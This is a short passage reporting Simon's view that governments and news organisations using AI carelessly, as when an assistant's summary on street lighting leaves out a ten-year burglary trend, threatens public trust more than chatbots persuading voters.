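Officials can turn an assistant's error into policy without any change in public opinion. If a council's staff use an assistant to summarise the evidence on street lighting and it omits the ten-year trend in burglaries, the council may spend its money on lamps. Simon is more worried about how governments and news organisations use AI than about chatbots that persuade voters. He fears that careless use will reduce people's trust in those institutions. People who believe AI has manipulated elections might also lose confidence in them, even if it has changed few votes.
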